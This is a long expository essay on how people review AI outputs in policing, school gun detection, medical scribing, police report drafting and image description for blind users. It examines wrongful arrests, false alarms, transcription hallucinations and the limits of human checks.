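Her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. According to the police timeline that Coen reproduces, her lawyer told the prosecutor on December 12 that there was evidence in her favour. A detective and the prosecutor interviewed her a week later, and she was free before Christmas. Nobody from the Fargo police had contacted her before the arrest, according to PPC Land.

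Lipps sued Fargo and a city detective for $10 million in September 2026. The city's lawyers deny all of her allegations and have asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026). Zibolski, who has since retired, had acknowledged "investigative errors" in March. One of Lipps's lawyers told Ratanpal that the authorities still had not said she had no part in the fraud (*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026).

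In September 2023, face recognition software at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger, a truck driver, as a man the casino had barred for sleeping on the premises. Police officer Richard Jager had Killinger in front of him when he considered the match. In body camera footage described in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, Jager raises the possibility that Killinger has a lookalike, which was the correct explanation, but then cites the software's "100%" match. Killinger spent 12 hours under arrest, according to Futurism.

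Jager's experience may have given him reason to trust the score. He has said he made such arrests up to hundreds of times under department policy, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. If most of those alerts were right, he would have learned to treat the software as reliable and had little practice spotting its mistakes.

The department may also have lost a chance to learn from this case. According to a report listed in the AI Incident Database, a Reno detective concluded that Jager had wrongly jailed Killinger, and testified that she was ordered not to write a report about it. A judge has since allowed Killinger to add the city to his lawsuit against Jager.

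### Who was supposed to check

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office was a defendant in Dillon's original lawsuit, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), but not in the amended one. In its response, quoted in Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office called the case "a people problem". It said that face recognition results are "never 'matches'" and that officers must investigate independently. It also said that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, and that any officer who makes that mistake is solely liable.

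The office is right that a candidate list cannot establish a person's identity, but it also assumes that the officer who receives a result knows how to investigate it. According to the ACLU, the FACES training materials leave users to decide whether there is a match and set no procedure or minimum image quality. Pinellas says it required Jacksonville Beach to send officers for training before they used the system, while Dillon's lawyers allege that the department did not train its officers adequately.

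Under Jacksonville Beach's written policy, face recognition results are "strictly investigative leads" and officers are to rely on the agency's own determination of identity, but the policy doesn't specify what that determination requires. An officer could reasonably think that a photo lineup was enough, and O'Connell held one. A more useful rule would list the kinds of evidence that count as independent and exclude any that depend on how the candidate looks.

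Other officials also pointed to checks made by someone else. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, whose own office had run the search, said he would probably throw out anyone who offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause. Jacksonville Beach police stressed that the State Attorney's Office decides whether to pursue a warrant. In Fargo, Zibolski defended the case against Lipps by explaining that a prosecutor had reviewed the investigation and a judge had found probable cause.

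Several people had reviewed each case, but a prosecutor or judge reading a warrant application sees mainly what the officer put in it. If the application omits the image quality, the other candidates and the evidence against the match, a second or third reviewer is unlikely to find the mistake. Adding reviewers helps only if they receive more of the evidence. A ruling in the Osorio case and the European rule that two people must confirm a match are attempts to make such review mandatory.

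### Staff reviewing live alerts

The Peppermill's system was a live one. Instead of searching a large gallery for one face, live face recognition compares everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist, and staff decide whether to act on each alert. The number of false alerts depends on both groups:

expected false alerts = people passing × people on the watchlist × false match rate

If 10,000 people pass a camera and the watchlist has 2,000 names, the software makes 20 million comparisons. At a false match rate of one in 10 million, that produces two false alerts. Staff can easily review that many, but they have only moments to review each one before the person disappears into the crowd.

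Early trials by London's Metropolitan Police give a rough idea of how well this review works. Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) analysed 42 alerts. Staff dismissed 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 had been matched incorrectly and eight correctly.

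Staff caught 16 of 30 false alerts, a detection rate of 53%, assuming that all 16 dismissed alerts were wrong and excluding the four people who got away. The rate would be lower if staff had dismissed anyone who was on the watchlist. Review therefore prevented about half of the mistaken stops, but most of the people officers stopped had still been misidentified.

The software has become far more accurate since then. The Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition for September 2024 to September 2025 recorded ten false alerts among more than three million faces, and 962 arrests. An officer needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. Dividing false alerts by the number of faces gives a much lower figure, because nearly all the faces belonged to people who were not on a watchlist and did not set off an alert. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts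 were wrong.

At that rate, an officer could handle a hundred alerts without seeing a false one, and people in visual search experiments miss the most targets when targets are rare. A mistaken alert on the street should still do less damage than a mistaken warrant, because officers can ask the person for identification before making an arrest. This safeguard works only if officers are willing to believe the identification over the alert, and the Reno officer arrested Killinger despite suspecting a doppelgänger.

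## School staff reviewing gun alerts from cameras

Many American schools use software that searches their camera footage for guns. Staff have to judge each alert quickly, as with live face recognition, but here a wrong decision can send armed police to a group of children or leave a real gunman unnoticed.

### How an alert reaches the police

In Baltimore County, Maryland, the school district uses software called Gun Detect from Omnilert, a Virginia company. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, and the district's own statements describe these steps:

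1. The software examines frames from the school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms, and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat.
2. If the estimate reaches a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and either dismiss it or forward it as an alert.
3. The district's own safety staff look at the forwarded image and confirm or cancel the alert.
4. If they confirm it, they notify the police.

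The vendor's reviewers see suspicious images all day, so they should be good at recognising guns, but they don't know the school. District reviewers may know that practice has just finished or that pupils are in costume, and they can phone someone in the building.

Some districts seem to rely mainly on the vendor to review alerts. ZeroEyes, a competitor, sends flagged images to its headquarters, where employees with military or police experience check them before the company alerts the school and the police.

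### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice, eating Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued an alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two district safety officials and a police liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
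- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that he had already put the empty bag in his pocket when officers pointed their guns at him. In an interview quoted in Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, he said they made him kneel and handcuffed his hands behind his back. The officers searched him and found only the bag.

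Allen and his friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. Their complaint alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four of them (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). No court has yet tested their claims.

The table combines the official accounts with the complaint's allegations.

| Who | Saw the image | Knew of the cancellation before police arrived |
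|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's reviewers | Yes, and allegedly forwarded it without noticing the mistake | Not known |
| Two district officials and the police liaison | Yes | Yes, they cancelled the alert |
| Principal | Yes, enlarged on a phone | No |
| School resource officer | Allegedly, in a screenshot from the principal | Apparently not |
| Officers who responded | Not known | No |

The responding officers had even less information than the principal. An alert shows an object that may be a gun and includes an image the recipient can examine, but by the time officers arrived, it had become a report of a person with a weapon. They showed Allen the image at some point, but it is unclear whether any of them had looked at it beforehand. The image was also 19 minutes old, and Allen no longer had anything in his hand. His pocket could have held either a gun or a crisp packet, and the officers could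 not tell which by looking at him from a distance.

### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and published its report in November 2025. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened a link in the text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after she had tried to contact safety staff and police had told her they had cleared the school grounds.

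Under the district's procedure, the central safety staff decide what to do about an alert. Principals receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes", so the principal was not supposed to be checking the image. But a principal who sees a possible gun at her school has an obvious reason to call somebody. The procedure apparently did not require the resource officer or the precinct to look up the alert's status after she called. That information was already available within the police department, whose own liaison had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes earlier.

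Sending alerts to more people makes this mistake more likely. Suppose 12 people besides the reviewers receive every alert, the reviewers cancel 1,000 alerts a year, and each recipient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting on any given cancelled alert without noticing the cancellation. The district should then expect 12 × 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1.2 mistakes a year. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts.

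The inspector general also recommended training twice a year, and asked staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained administrators and its police partners that November. The district could not give investigators any training attendance records, so it is uncertain how much training the administrators and police had received before the incident.

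The district had already told principals to contact the head of school safety or another senior official directly if they had concerns. That would help only if someone answered, and the Kenwood principal said she had tried to reach safety staff. Forwarding a screenshot from the app could also mislead people, because it would not show that someone had later cancelled the alert.

A stronger safeguard would work even if the principal made the same mistake again. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the students' lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, proposes recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system. It would also require dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers and to tell the officers that the call came from an AI alert. At Kenwood, the status check alone would probably have been enough if the dispatcher knew the report had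 started with Omnilert.

After the incident, Omnilert said that the process "had functioned as intended", according to the complaint as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). This fairly describes the first two minutes, when the software flagged a suspicious object and people correctly decided it was harmless. It does not cover the failure to pass on their decision, and the inspector general thought the design of the alerts could contribute to that failure. When the students sued, the company said it was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced".

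The district had a protocol, and the reviewers followed it. The students' complaint therefore goes too far when it alleges that officials introduced the system with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", as quoted by Griffith (2026) in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*. The students ask the court to stop the county using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. The district still stands by the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

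The inspector general also concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it analyzes objects and movement, not race. That doesn't rule out higher error rates for some groups. For example, a dark object may be harder to make out against dark skin. Investigators would have to compare false alerts across groups to find out. Allen's grandfather questioned how people responded to the alert, doubting that the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen, who is Black, and his teammates had been white.

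### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, seven weeks after the Kenwood incident, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after an AI system flagged a student's clarinet as a possible gun. The alert described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). The student was in costume for a themed dress-up day. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025), citing the police file, reports that he was also wearing a tactical vest.

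ZeroEyes says trained employees review every alert before it goes out, so at least one person presumably looked at this image and approved the alert. Neither news report describes a review by school staff before the lockdown. A police officer was already searching classrooms when dispatchers told him a closer look at the image suggested the rifle might be a band instrument. He then found the student in the band room, where pupils were hiding.

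In Oviedo, the first human check failed, but a later one succeeded, and the officer learned the result in time to change what he was looking for. A review by district staff might have prevented the lockdown there, since they could have known about the dress-up day. At Kenwood, the correct decision came before anyone called the precinct, but the officers never learned of it.

Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company had made an error and said it was better to send police than not. The claim about the image was wrong, but he may be right about sending police, since the student looked like someone aiming a rifle. If a company counts such an alert as a success because the response was reasonable, its accuracy figures will be a poor measure of how often it correctly identifies guns.

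### Why nearly all alerts are false

In Baltimore County, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software initially flagged. Of the alerts the company forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required police notification. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one in 2,500 initial flags required police notification.

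The lawsuit cites the second figure as evidence that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that some of those alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the share of outright mistakes was lower. Still, when guns are rare, even very good software will produce mostly false alerts.

Consider a district with 7,000 cameras, roughly the number Baltimore County gave in 2025 (the inspector general counted 9,500). All the other numbers in this example are assumptions:

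- The cameras run for 180 school days a year, and the software wrongly flags something on each camera once every 50 days.
- Five real guns appear on camera in a year, and the software flags four of them.
- The vendor's reviewers dismiss 96% of the false flags and none of the real guns.

| Per year | False | Real guns | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images the software flags | 25,200 | 4 | 0.02% |
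| Alerts the vendor forwards | 1,008 | 4 | 0.4% |

If the software examines one frame per second for eight hours a day, it processes about 36 billion frames a year and wrongly flags one in 1.4 million. Even at that rate, more than 99% of the forwarded alerts are false. Halving the false flags would raise the share of forwarded alerts that show a real gun to only 0.8%.

A score on an individual alert does little to change this. According to the complaint, the software gave Allen's crisp packet a 90% probability of being a gun. If such scores were accurate, nine in ten alerts with that score would show guns. Because so few alerts require police, that could be true only if 90% scores were very rare.

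In this example, the district's staff receive five or six alerts per school day and see a real gun about once every nine weeks. Someone who cancelled every alert without looking would be right 99.6% of the time, so high accuracy would not show that a reviewer was checking carefully. People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network, quoted by The Washington Post, warns of "alarm fatigue" from false reports.

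But missing a gun could cost lives, which gives reviewers a strong reason to pass on anything doubtful. It makes sense to forward an image when

chance of a gun × loss from a missed gun > chance of no gun × loss from a false alarm

If missing a gun is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer should forward any image with more than about a 0.1% chance of showing a gun. Alaimo says that school and police officials want the alert even if the reviewer has only "a fraction of a doubt". Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union also expects reviewers to forward doubtful images, but he considers this a weakness. He argues that a reviewer who receives a computer's gun alert and knows that seconds may matter will lean towards calling the object a weapon.

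The right threshold for forwarding an image depends on what happens next. When district staff check the image again, a false alarm takes up a minute or two of their time, but when police respond immediately, officers may point guns at a teenager. If that makes a false alarm ten times as harmful, the reviewer in the example should require a 1% chance of a gun instead of 0.1%. A vendor that uses the 0.1% threshold in both cases will send police to too many harmless scenes.

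### What nobody has measured

The published figures do not show how many guns the systems miss, because that would require a count of all the guns that appeared on camera, including those that never caused an alert. The 96% that Omnilert filtered out could also include real guns that its reviewers mistook for something harmless.

The software sometimes misses guns. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. The system did not detect his gun because he was too far from the cameras, according to a CNN report cited by The Washington Post. Human reviewers could not have corrected this because they see only the images that the software flags.

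ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. Without the number of missed weapons and false alerts over the same period, we can't calculate what share of weapons the system detects or what share of its alerts are correct. A live demonstration in 2021 at Oviedo High School, in the same district as Lawton Chiles, showed that the system could detect guns, but not how often it does so in everyday use.

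A district could estimate sensitivity by having staff carry replica guns past its cameras in an empty school, at different distances and in different light. It would need to tell the police about the test but should not tell the reviewers, so that the test also measures how many real-looking guns they dismiss. Ten minutes after canceling the staged alerts, the district could ask everyone who received one whether it was still active.

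## Doctors and police officers checking text made from recordings

A reviewer can examine the still image that comes with a gun alert in seconds, but checking a summary of a 15-minute conversation against the audio takes about 15 minutes. Reading the summary alone takes one or two.

Doctors and police officers now use software that turns recordings of consultations and incidents into draft notes and reports. They usually witnessed what was recorded, so the quickest check is to compare the draft with what they remember. Their memory doesn't depend on the software, but it is unreliable for doses, dates and exact words, and reading the draft can change it.

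These tools save little time that could be spent on better checks. According to research cited by the ACLU, AI note-writing saves doctors about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, which is less than it would take to replay a single 15-minute consultation.

### Sentences that nobody said

Speech recognition software can hallucinate, just as image models do. The best-known evidence concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested it on 13,140 short recordings of interviews, some with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They looked for invented passages in three steps:

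1. They ran the recordings through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May.
2. A program picked out recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than a human transcript.
3. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 recordings, or 1.4%.

The method works because invented text tends to change from one run to the next. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about sticks dipped in egg wash. The spoken words came out almost the same both times. The method misses any sentence that Whisper invented identically in both runs, so 1.4% is probably an undercount.

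Koenecke and colleagues considered 38% of the transcripts with hallucinations harmful. In some, Whisper had added violence, such as a killing in a story about a boy and an umbrella. In others, it had added names, relationships, illnesses or a line thanking the audience for watching. A reader will probably notice a killing or a thank-you to viewers, but not an invented relative. For example, after a sentence about a father climbing a tree to fetch a pet, Whisper added "That's my daughter", which fits the story well enough to go unnoticed.

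Pauses in speech seem to contribute to hallucinations. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that Whisper sometimes generates text from background noise when nobody is speaking. Recordings of people with aphasia contained no detectable speech for 41% of their length on average, and 1.7% of them led to hallucinations. For other speakers, the figures were 15% and 1.2%. In the study's statistical model, raising the silent share from 15% to 41% increases the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. The observed odds were about 42% higher for people with aphasia, so pauses probably explain only part of the difference.

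These figures are out of date. When the researchers retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after an update to Whisper, only 12 still produced hallucinations. Speech recognisers from five other companies produced none on the same recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison was unfair to Whisper.

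Newer tests show that other recognisers also invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three systems from other developers wrote text for 25% to 29% of recordings that contained only noise. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3 on recordings without speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% on a different set and reduced it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal state (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026).

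These rates depend on which noise is used, and they are weak evidence about ordinary speech. They are most relevant to silent stretches of a recording, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

### Notes drafted for doctors

A medical scribe is software that transcribes a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to edit and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Many of the consultations used actors as patients, and the researchers had written 40 of the 142.

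AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and two models then tried to refute each important one. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error survived this check. The figure was 24.8% after excluding invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented. A clinician from outside the study reviewed 12 of the surviving errors and confirmed all of them.

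Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that supposedly took place over the telephone. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note included an examination section describing the rash. That doctor could recognise the mistake from memory, but another doctor reading the note later would have no reason to doubt it.

The error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same candidate errors, it confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. The table compares their main result with others they summarise.

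| What the reviewers counted | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with at least one important error | AI models applying a strict standard | 31.3% |
| Notes with a hallucination | Raters in a vendor's study | 31% of AI notes, 20% of physicians' own notes |
| Notes with errors | Another vendor's automated reviewer | 24.4% |
| Notes with errors, in the same vendor's study | Clinicians without software | 6.2% |
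| Notes with an accidental omission | Physicians rating their own AI-drafted notes | 18% |
| Note sentences with a hallucination | 50 doctors | 1.47% |
| Transcript sentences with something omitted from the note | 50 doctors | 3.45% |

As with radiology drafts, small error rates add up. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and hallucinations occur independently, about 26% of 20-sentence notes will have at least one.

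The gap between 24.4% and 6.2% could mean that clinicians overlook three quarters of the errors, or that the automated reviewer flags many harmless sentences. Both are probably true to some extent. The 20% figure for notes that physicians wrote themselves shows that errors also occur without the software.

Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in several audits by human reviewers. They are hard to catch, as they are in radiology drafts, because the doctor has to remember something the draft doesn't hint at. Software doesn't yet solve this problem. The AI checkers tested in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) could verify what a note contained but did little better than chance at recognising what it left out.

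### What doctors correct

*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* cites an earlier analysis in which doctors edited most AI drafts before signing them, especially the part with the diagnosis and treatment plan. That part contains their own reasoning, which they should remember best. But they also edited to follow the conventions of their specialty and to meet billing and legal requirements, so the share of edited notes is a poor measure of the share of errors they caught.

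Some of the errors that doctors have caught were obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, from a clinic that works in Dutch, describes an AI scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for "plant care" and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. The clinic also caught a line advising a patient to continue chemotherapy, when the patient had only mentioned having had cancer. That line would look normal in many notes, and a cardiologist in a hurry could easily sign it.

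Doctors can't correct a note from memory if they never heard the correct information. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes, ten in translating the patient's words and ten in translating the clinician's. The first scribe carried 11 mistakes into its notes, eight from the patient's words and three from the clinician's. The second carried over 12, all ten from the patient's words and two from the clinician's. In one case, the interpreter left out the patient's remark about not hearing well.

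A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would remember the interpreter's version, which agrees with the note. Someone who understands both languages would have to listen to the recording to find the mistake.

Checking a note against the recording requires the recording to still exist. Deleting it protects patients, because it contains everything they said, including private matters that don't belong in the note. But once it is deleted, neither the doctor nor the patient can use it to settle a disagreement about what was said. A clinic could limit both problems by keeping the audio until the patient has had time to read the note and object, then deleting it.

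### How Draft One writes a police report

Police usually keep body-camera footage as evidence, so an officer's draft report is easier to check than a note whose recording is gone. The best-documented tool is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells the cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. Software transcribes the audio from the footage. The officer can request a draft five minutes after the recording ends.
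2. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length.
3. The officer can type or dictate further details, prompted by suggestions that the software generates from the transcript.
4. A language model writes the narrative, normally in the first person. It leaves bracketed gaps where the audio lacks necessary information.
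5. The officer edits the draft and types their name under a statement that it accurately represents what they remember.

The recording and its transcript are available beside the draft, which makes it easier to check a particular sentence. But comparing the draft with the transcript reveals only mistakes made in summarizing the transcript. If the software misheard a street name, the transcript and the draft will contain the same error, and the officer has to listen to the audio to catch it.

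Some users of Axon's evidence system may be unable to check text against the recording. When a department creates a new user role, the role has no permission to play recordings by default, although its users can still read transcripts and use Draft One. An administrator has to grant access to the footage separately.

### What the audio leaves out

Draft One doesn't process the video, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The draft will therefore leave out a silent shove, a nod or an object in someone's hand unless somebody mentions it. EFF quotes a deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, who also said that the software can't pick up what officers saw but didn't say.

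Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see and do. This gets more events into the draft but does not verify them. If an officer calls out that a man is reaching for his waistband, the statement can appear in the draft even if it is false, and someone would have to watch the video to check it.

Words can also be ambiguous without the video. EFF asks whether the software might mistake a person's repeated "yeah", said only to show that they are listening, for agreement or even a confession.

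A recording can also pick up sound that isn't part of the incident. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-written report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. A police sergeant explained in an interview quoted by Techdirt that *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. The police noticed this obvious error, but a line of dialogue from a crime drama might have been much harder to spot in the report.

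### Getting officers to read the draft

Axon has built several safeguards into Draft One:

- **Gaps.** The software rejects a report that still contains a bracketed gap.
- **Planted errors.** A department can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels. The officer can't submit the report until they are gone.
- **Minimum edits.** A department can require officers to change 10% to 40% of the words, or only warn them if they change too few.
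- **Blocked cases.** By default, officers can't use Draft One for felonies or arrests, but a department can lift this restriction.

The gaps and planted errors make officers look at the text, but officers can fill the gaps and remove the errors without comparing the text with the recording. An officer can delete the planted squirrels and still miss a wrong house number. The requirement to edit 10% of the draft is also weak, because an officer can change 40 words of a 400-word draft by filling gaps or moving sentences around.

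Subtler planted errors would be a better test. The software could change a street name or the order of two events and record whether the officer corrected it before trying to submit the report, which would give a department an actual detection rate. It could then point out any planted errors that remain. An officer might later remember the false street name, so the planted errors should be in details that don't matter to the case.

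An investigation by the magazine Mother Jones found that some police departments had switched off the optional safeguards, according to Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025). EFF also reports that a bug let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

Even a careful officer may come to remember the incident as the draft describes it, a problem the ACLU considers unsolvable. Dictating an account before seeing the draft would help, and Draft One lets officers do this. But Axon doesn't store what they dictate or type at that stage, so the account least influenced by the software can survive only as part of the draft.

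### Time and quality

Axon has publicised an officer's estimate that Draft One cut report-writing time by 82%. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested this in Manchester, New Hampshire, by randomly assigning 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual. Across 755 timed reports, Draft One made no significant difference to writing time. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a saving of ten minutes on reports that had taken about 55 minutes, so it could have missed a smaller saving.

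The officers spent much of their time removing irrelevant material, correcting inaccuracies and adding missing facts, according to a Forbes account of the study quoted by Techdirt. They may therefore have saved no time because they were checking the drafts. The Heber City sergeant says AI saves him six to eight hours a week, but that is less encouraging if much of the saving comes from checking less rather than typing less.

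Some other police tools have slowed work down. Hertfordshire police in England tried software that turns recorded interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. It sometimes hallucinated, according to the Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, and the ACLU says it added 18.5 minutes per incident. In Lafayette, Indiana, officers tested Form One, a separate Axon product that fills in report forms. They found that it got names and number plates wrong even when these were stated clearly in the footage, and one officer said that a 30-second form now took three minutes. Axon described the version they used as early access.

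The best evidence on quality is a study, described by the ACLU, in which 92 senior officers rated police reports without knowing which had been drafted with Draft One. They could not tell the two kinds apart, and their ratings of overall quality did not reliably differ. But they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, a drop from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

These ratings measure how accurate a report seemed to experienced readers, not how many of its statements were true. Accuracy was one of five qualities they rated, and if the five ratings were independent, chance alone would produce a result this strong on at least one of them about 18% of the time. A more direct test would compare the reports with the footage and count the errors that remained.

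### California's law and the first draft

Until recently, Draft One did not store its drafts, so even a person with the footage and the signed report could not tell which mistakes had come from the software. An Axon product manager quoted by EFF said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. In its guide, Axon gives a different reason for not saving an officer's work in one version of the product, which is to avoid storing reports outside a department's own records system.

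California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, according to KVPR (2025). The law requires officers who use AI to write a report to disclose this in the report. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the report must also name every AI program used, and the officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that the facts are correct.

Police departments must also keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report, as the legal summary *SB 524* explains. They must record who used the AI and which audio or video it worked from. Only the signed report, not the AI's draft, counts as the officer's statement, so the officer can't easily disown a sentence in it by blaming the software. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told the Associated Press in 2024 that prosecutors feared officers would use this excuse, as Fortune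 (2024) reports.

With the first draft, a defence lawyer or auditor can trace a disputed statement to its origin:

| Does the audio support the statement? | In the first draft? | In the signed report? | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The software got it wrong and the officer missed it |
| No | Yes | No | The software got it wrong and the officer caught it |
| No | No | Yes | The officer added it, perhaps from something they saw |
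| Yes | No | Yes | The officer restored something the software had left out |
| Yes | No | No | The software left it out and the officer did not add it |

Without the first draft, the first and third rows look identical. A lawyer would see a statement that the audio does not support, but could not tell whether the officer had witnessed the event or overlooked a hallucination. The first two rows are harder to interpret if the officer dictated details before the software wrote the draft, because the statement may have come from the officer. The video can help settle such cases.

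A department could also use the drafts to measure how well its officers check them. The detection rate is the number of errors in the second row divided by the total in the first two rows, counted across a random sample of reports. The law doesn't require this calculation, but it preserves the drafts needed for it.

Axon, citing new legislation, scheduled a feature for December 2025 that lets American police departments keep original drafts. It is off by default, so a department in California has to switch it on. The software inserts planted errors after it saves the original draft, so the saved version does not contain them and nobody should mistake them for hallucinations.

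Departments can also choose to delete drafts automatically with the footage. Axon warns against this setting where reports must be kept longer than the evidence. A department that keeps the draft still needs the footage to make the comparison in the table, and a record of which video the software used is little help after that video has been deleted.

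## Blind and low-vision users of image description apps

Blind people and many people with low vision can verify an app's description of an image only against something other than the image, because they cannot see it well enough to check. A blind person who photographs a letter to find out what it is about has both the letter and the photograph but cannot see either. By contrast, a doctor who doubts a draft note can compare it with what they remember, and a police officer can usually replay the footage.

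### What the apps do

Seeing AI, a phone app from Microsoft, reads printed text aloud, identifies products from their barcodes, names colours and describes scenes. Be My AI is part of Be My Eyes, an app that also connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. It sends the user's photograph to a multimodal model from OpenAI, returns a detailed description and answers follow-up questions. Some people use general chatbots in the same way.

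Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, interviewed 14 people about how they used Be My AI. Participants explored the layout of rooms, looked for dropped earbuds, matched clothes, checked their make-up and found out what their dogs were doing on walks. Follow-up questions matter because a first description is general. One person on social media got a full description of eggs in a frying pan, then had to ask whether any shell had fallen in.

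### How people check without seeing the picture

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024), a University of Michigan study, gives the most detailed account of how users check these descriptions. It is based on interviews with 26 regular users of image description apps in the autumn of 2023. All but one were totally blind or could perceive only light.

Users can recognize some mistakes without checking them. When an app read out a web address ending in "dot corn", the listener knew it was "dot com", and another user worked out that "Heetos" were Cheetos. People get used to these text recognition errors. A multimodal model's mistakes tend to sound more natural. In *I look at it as the king of knowledge* (Adnin and Das, 2024), a woman recalls that Be My AI described the pattern on her raincoat as hearts and stars, which sounds at least as likely as the actual pattern of clouds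 and raindrops.

Checking an object by touch or sound takes almost no effort if it is within reach. An app identified one Michigan participant's item as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the user could feel corn on the cob under the cellophane. Another shook tins to tell beans from tomatoes. These checks work only for people who know how the object should feel or sound, and they can't distinguish two flavours of the same drink. Hong and Kacorri (2024) point out in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* that neither touch nor smell helps with a distant object or a whole scene.

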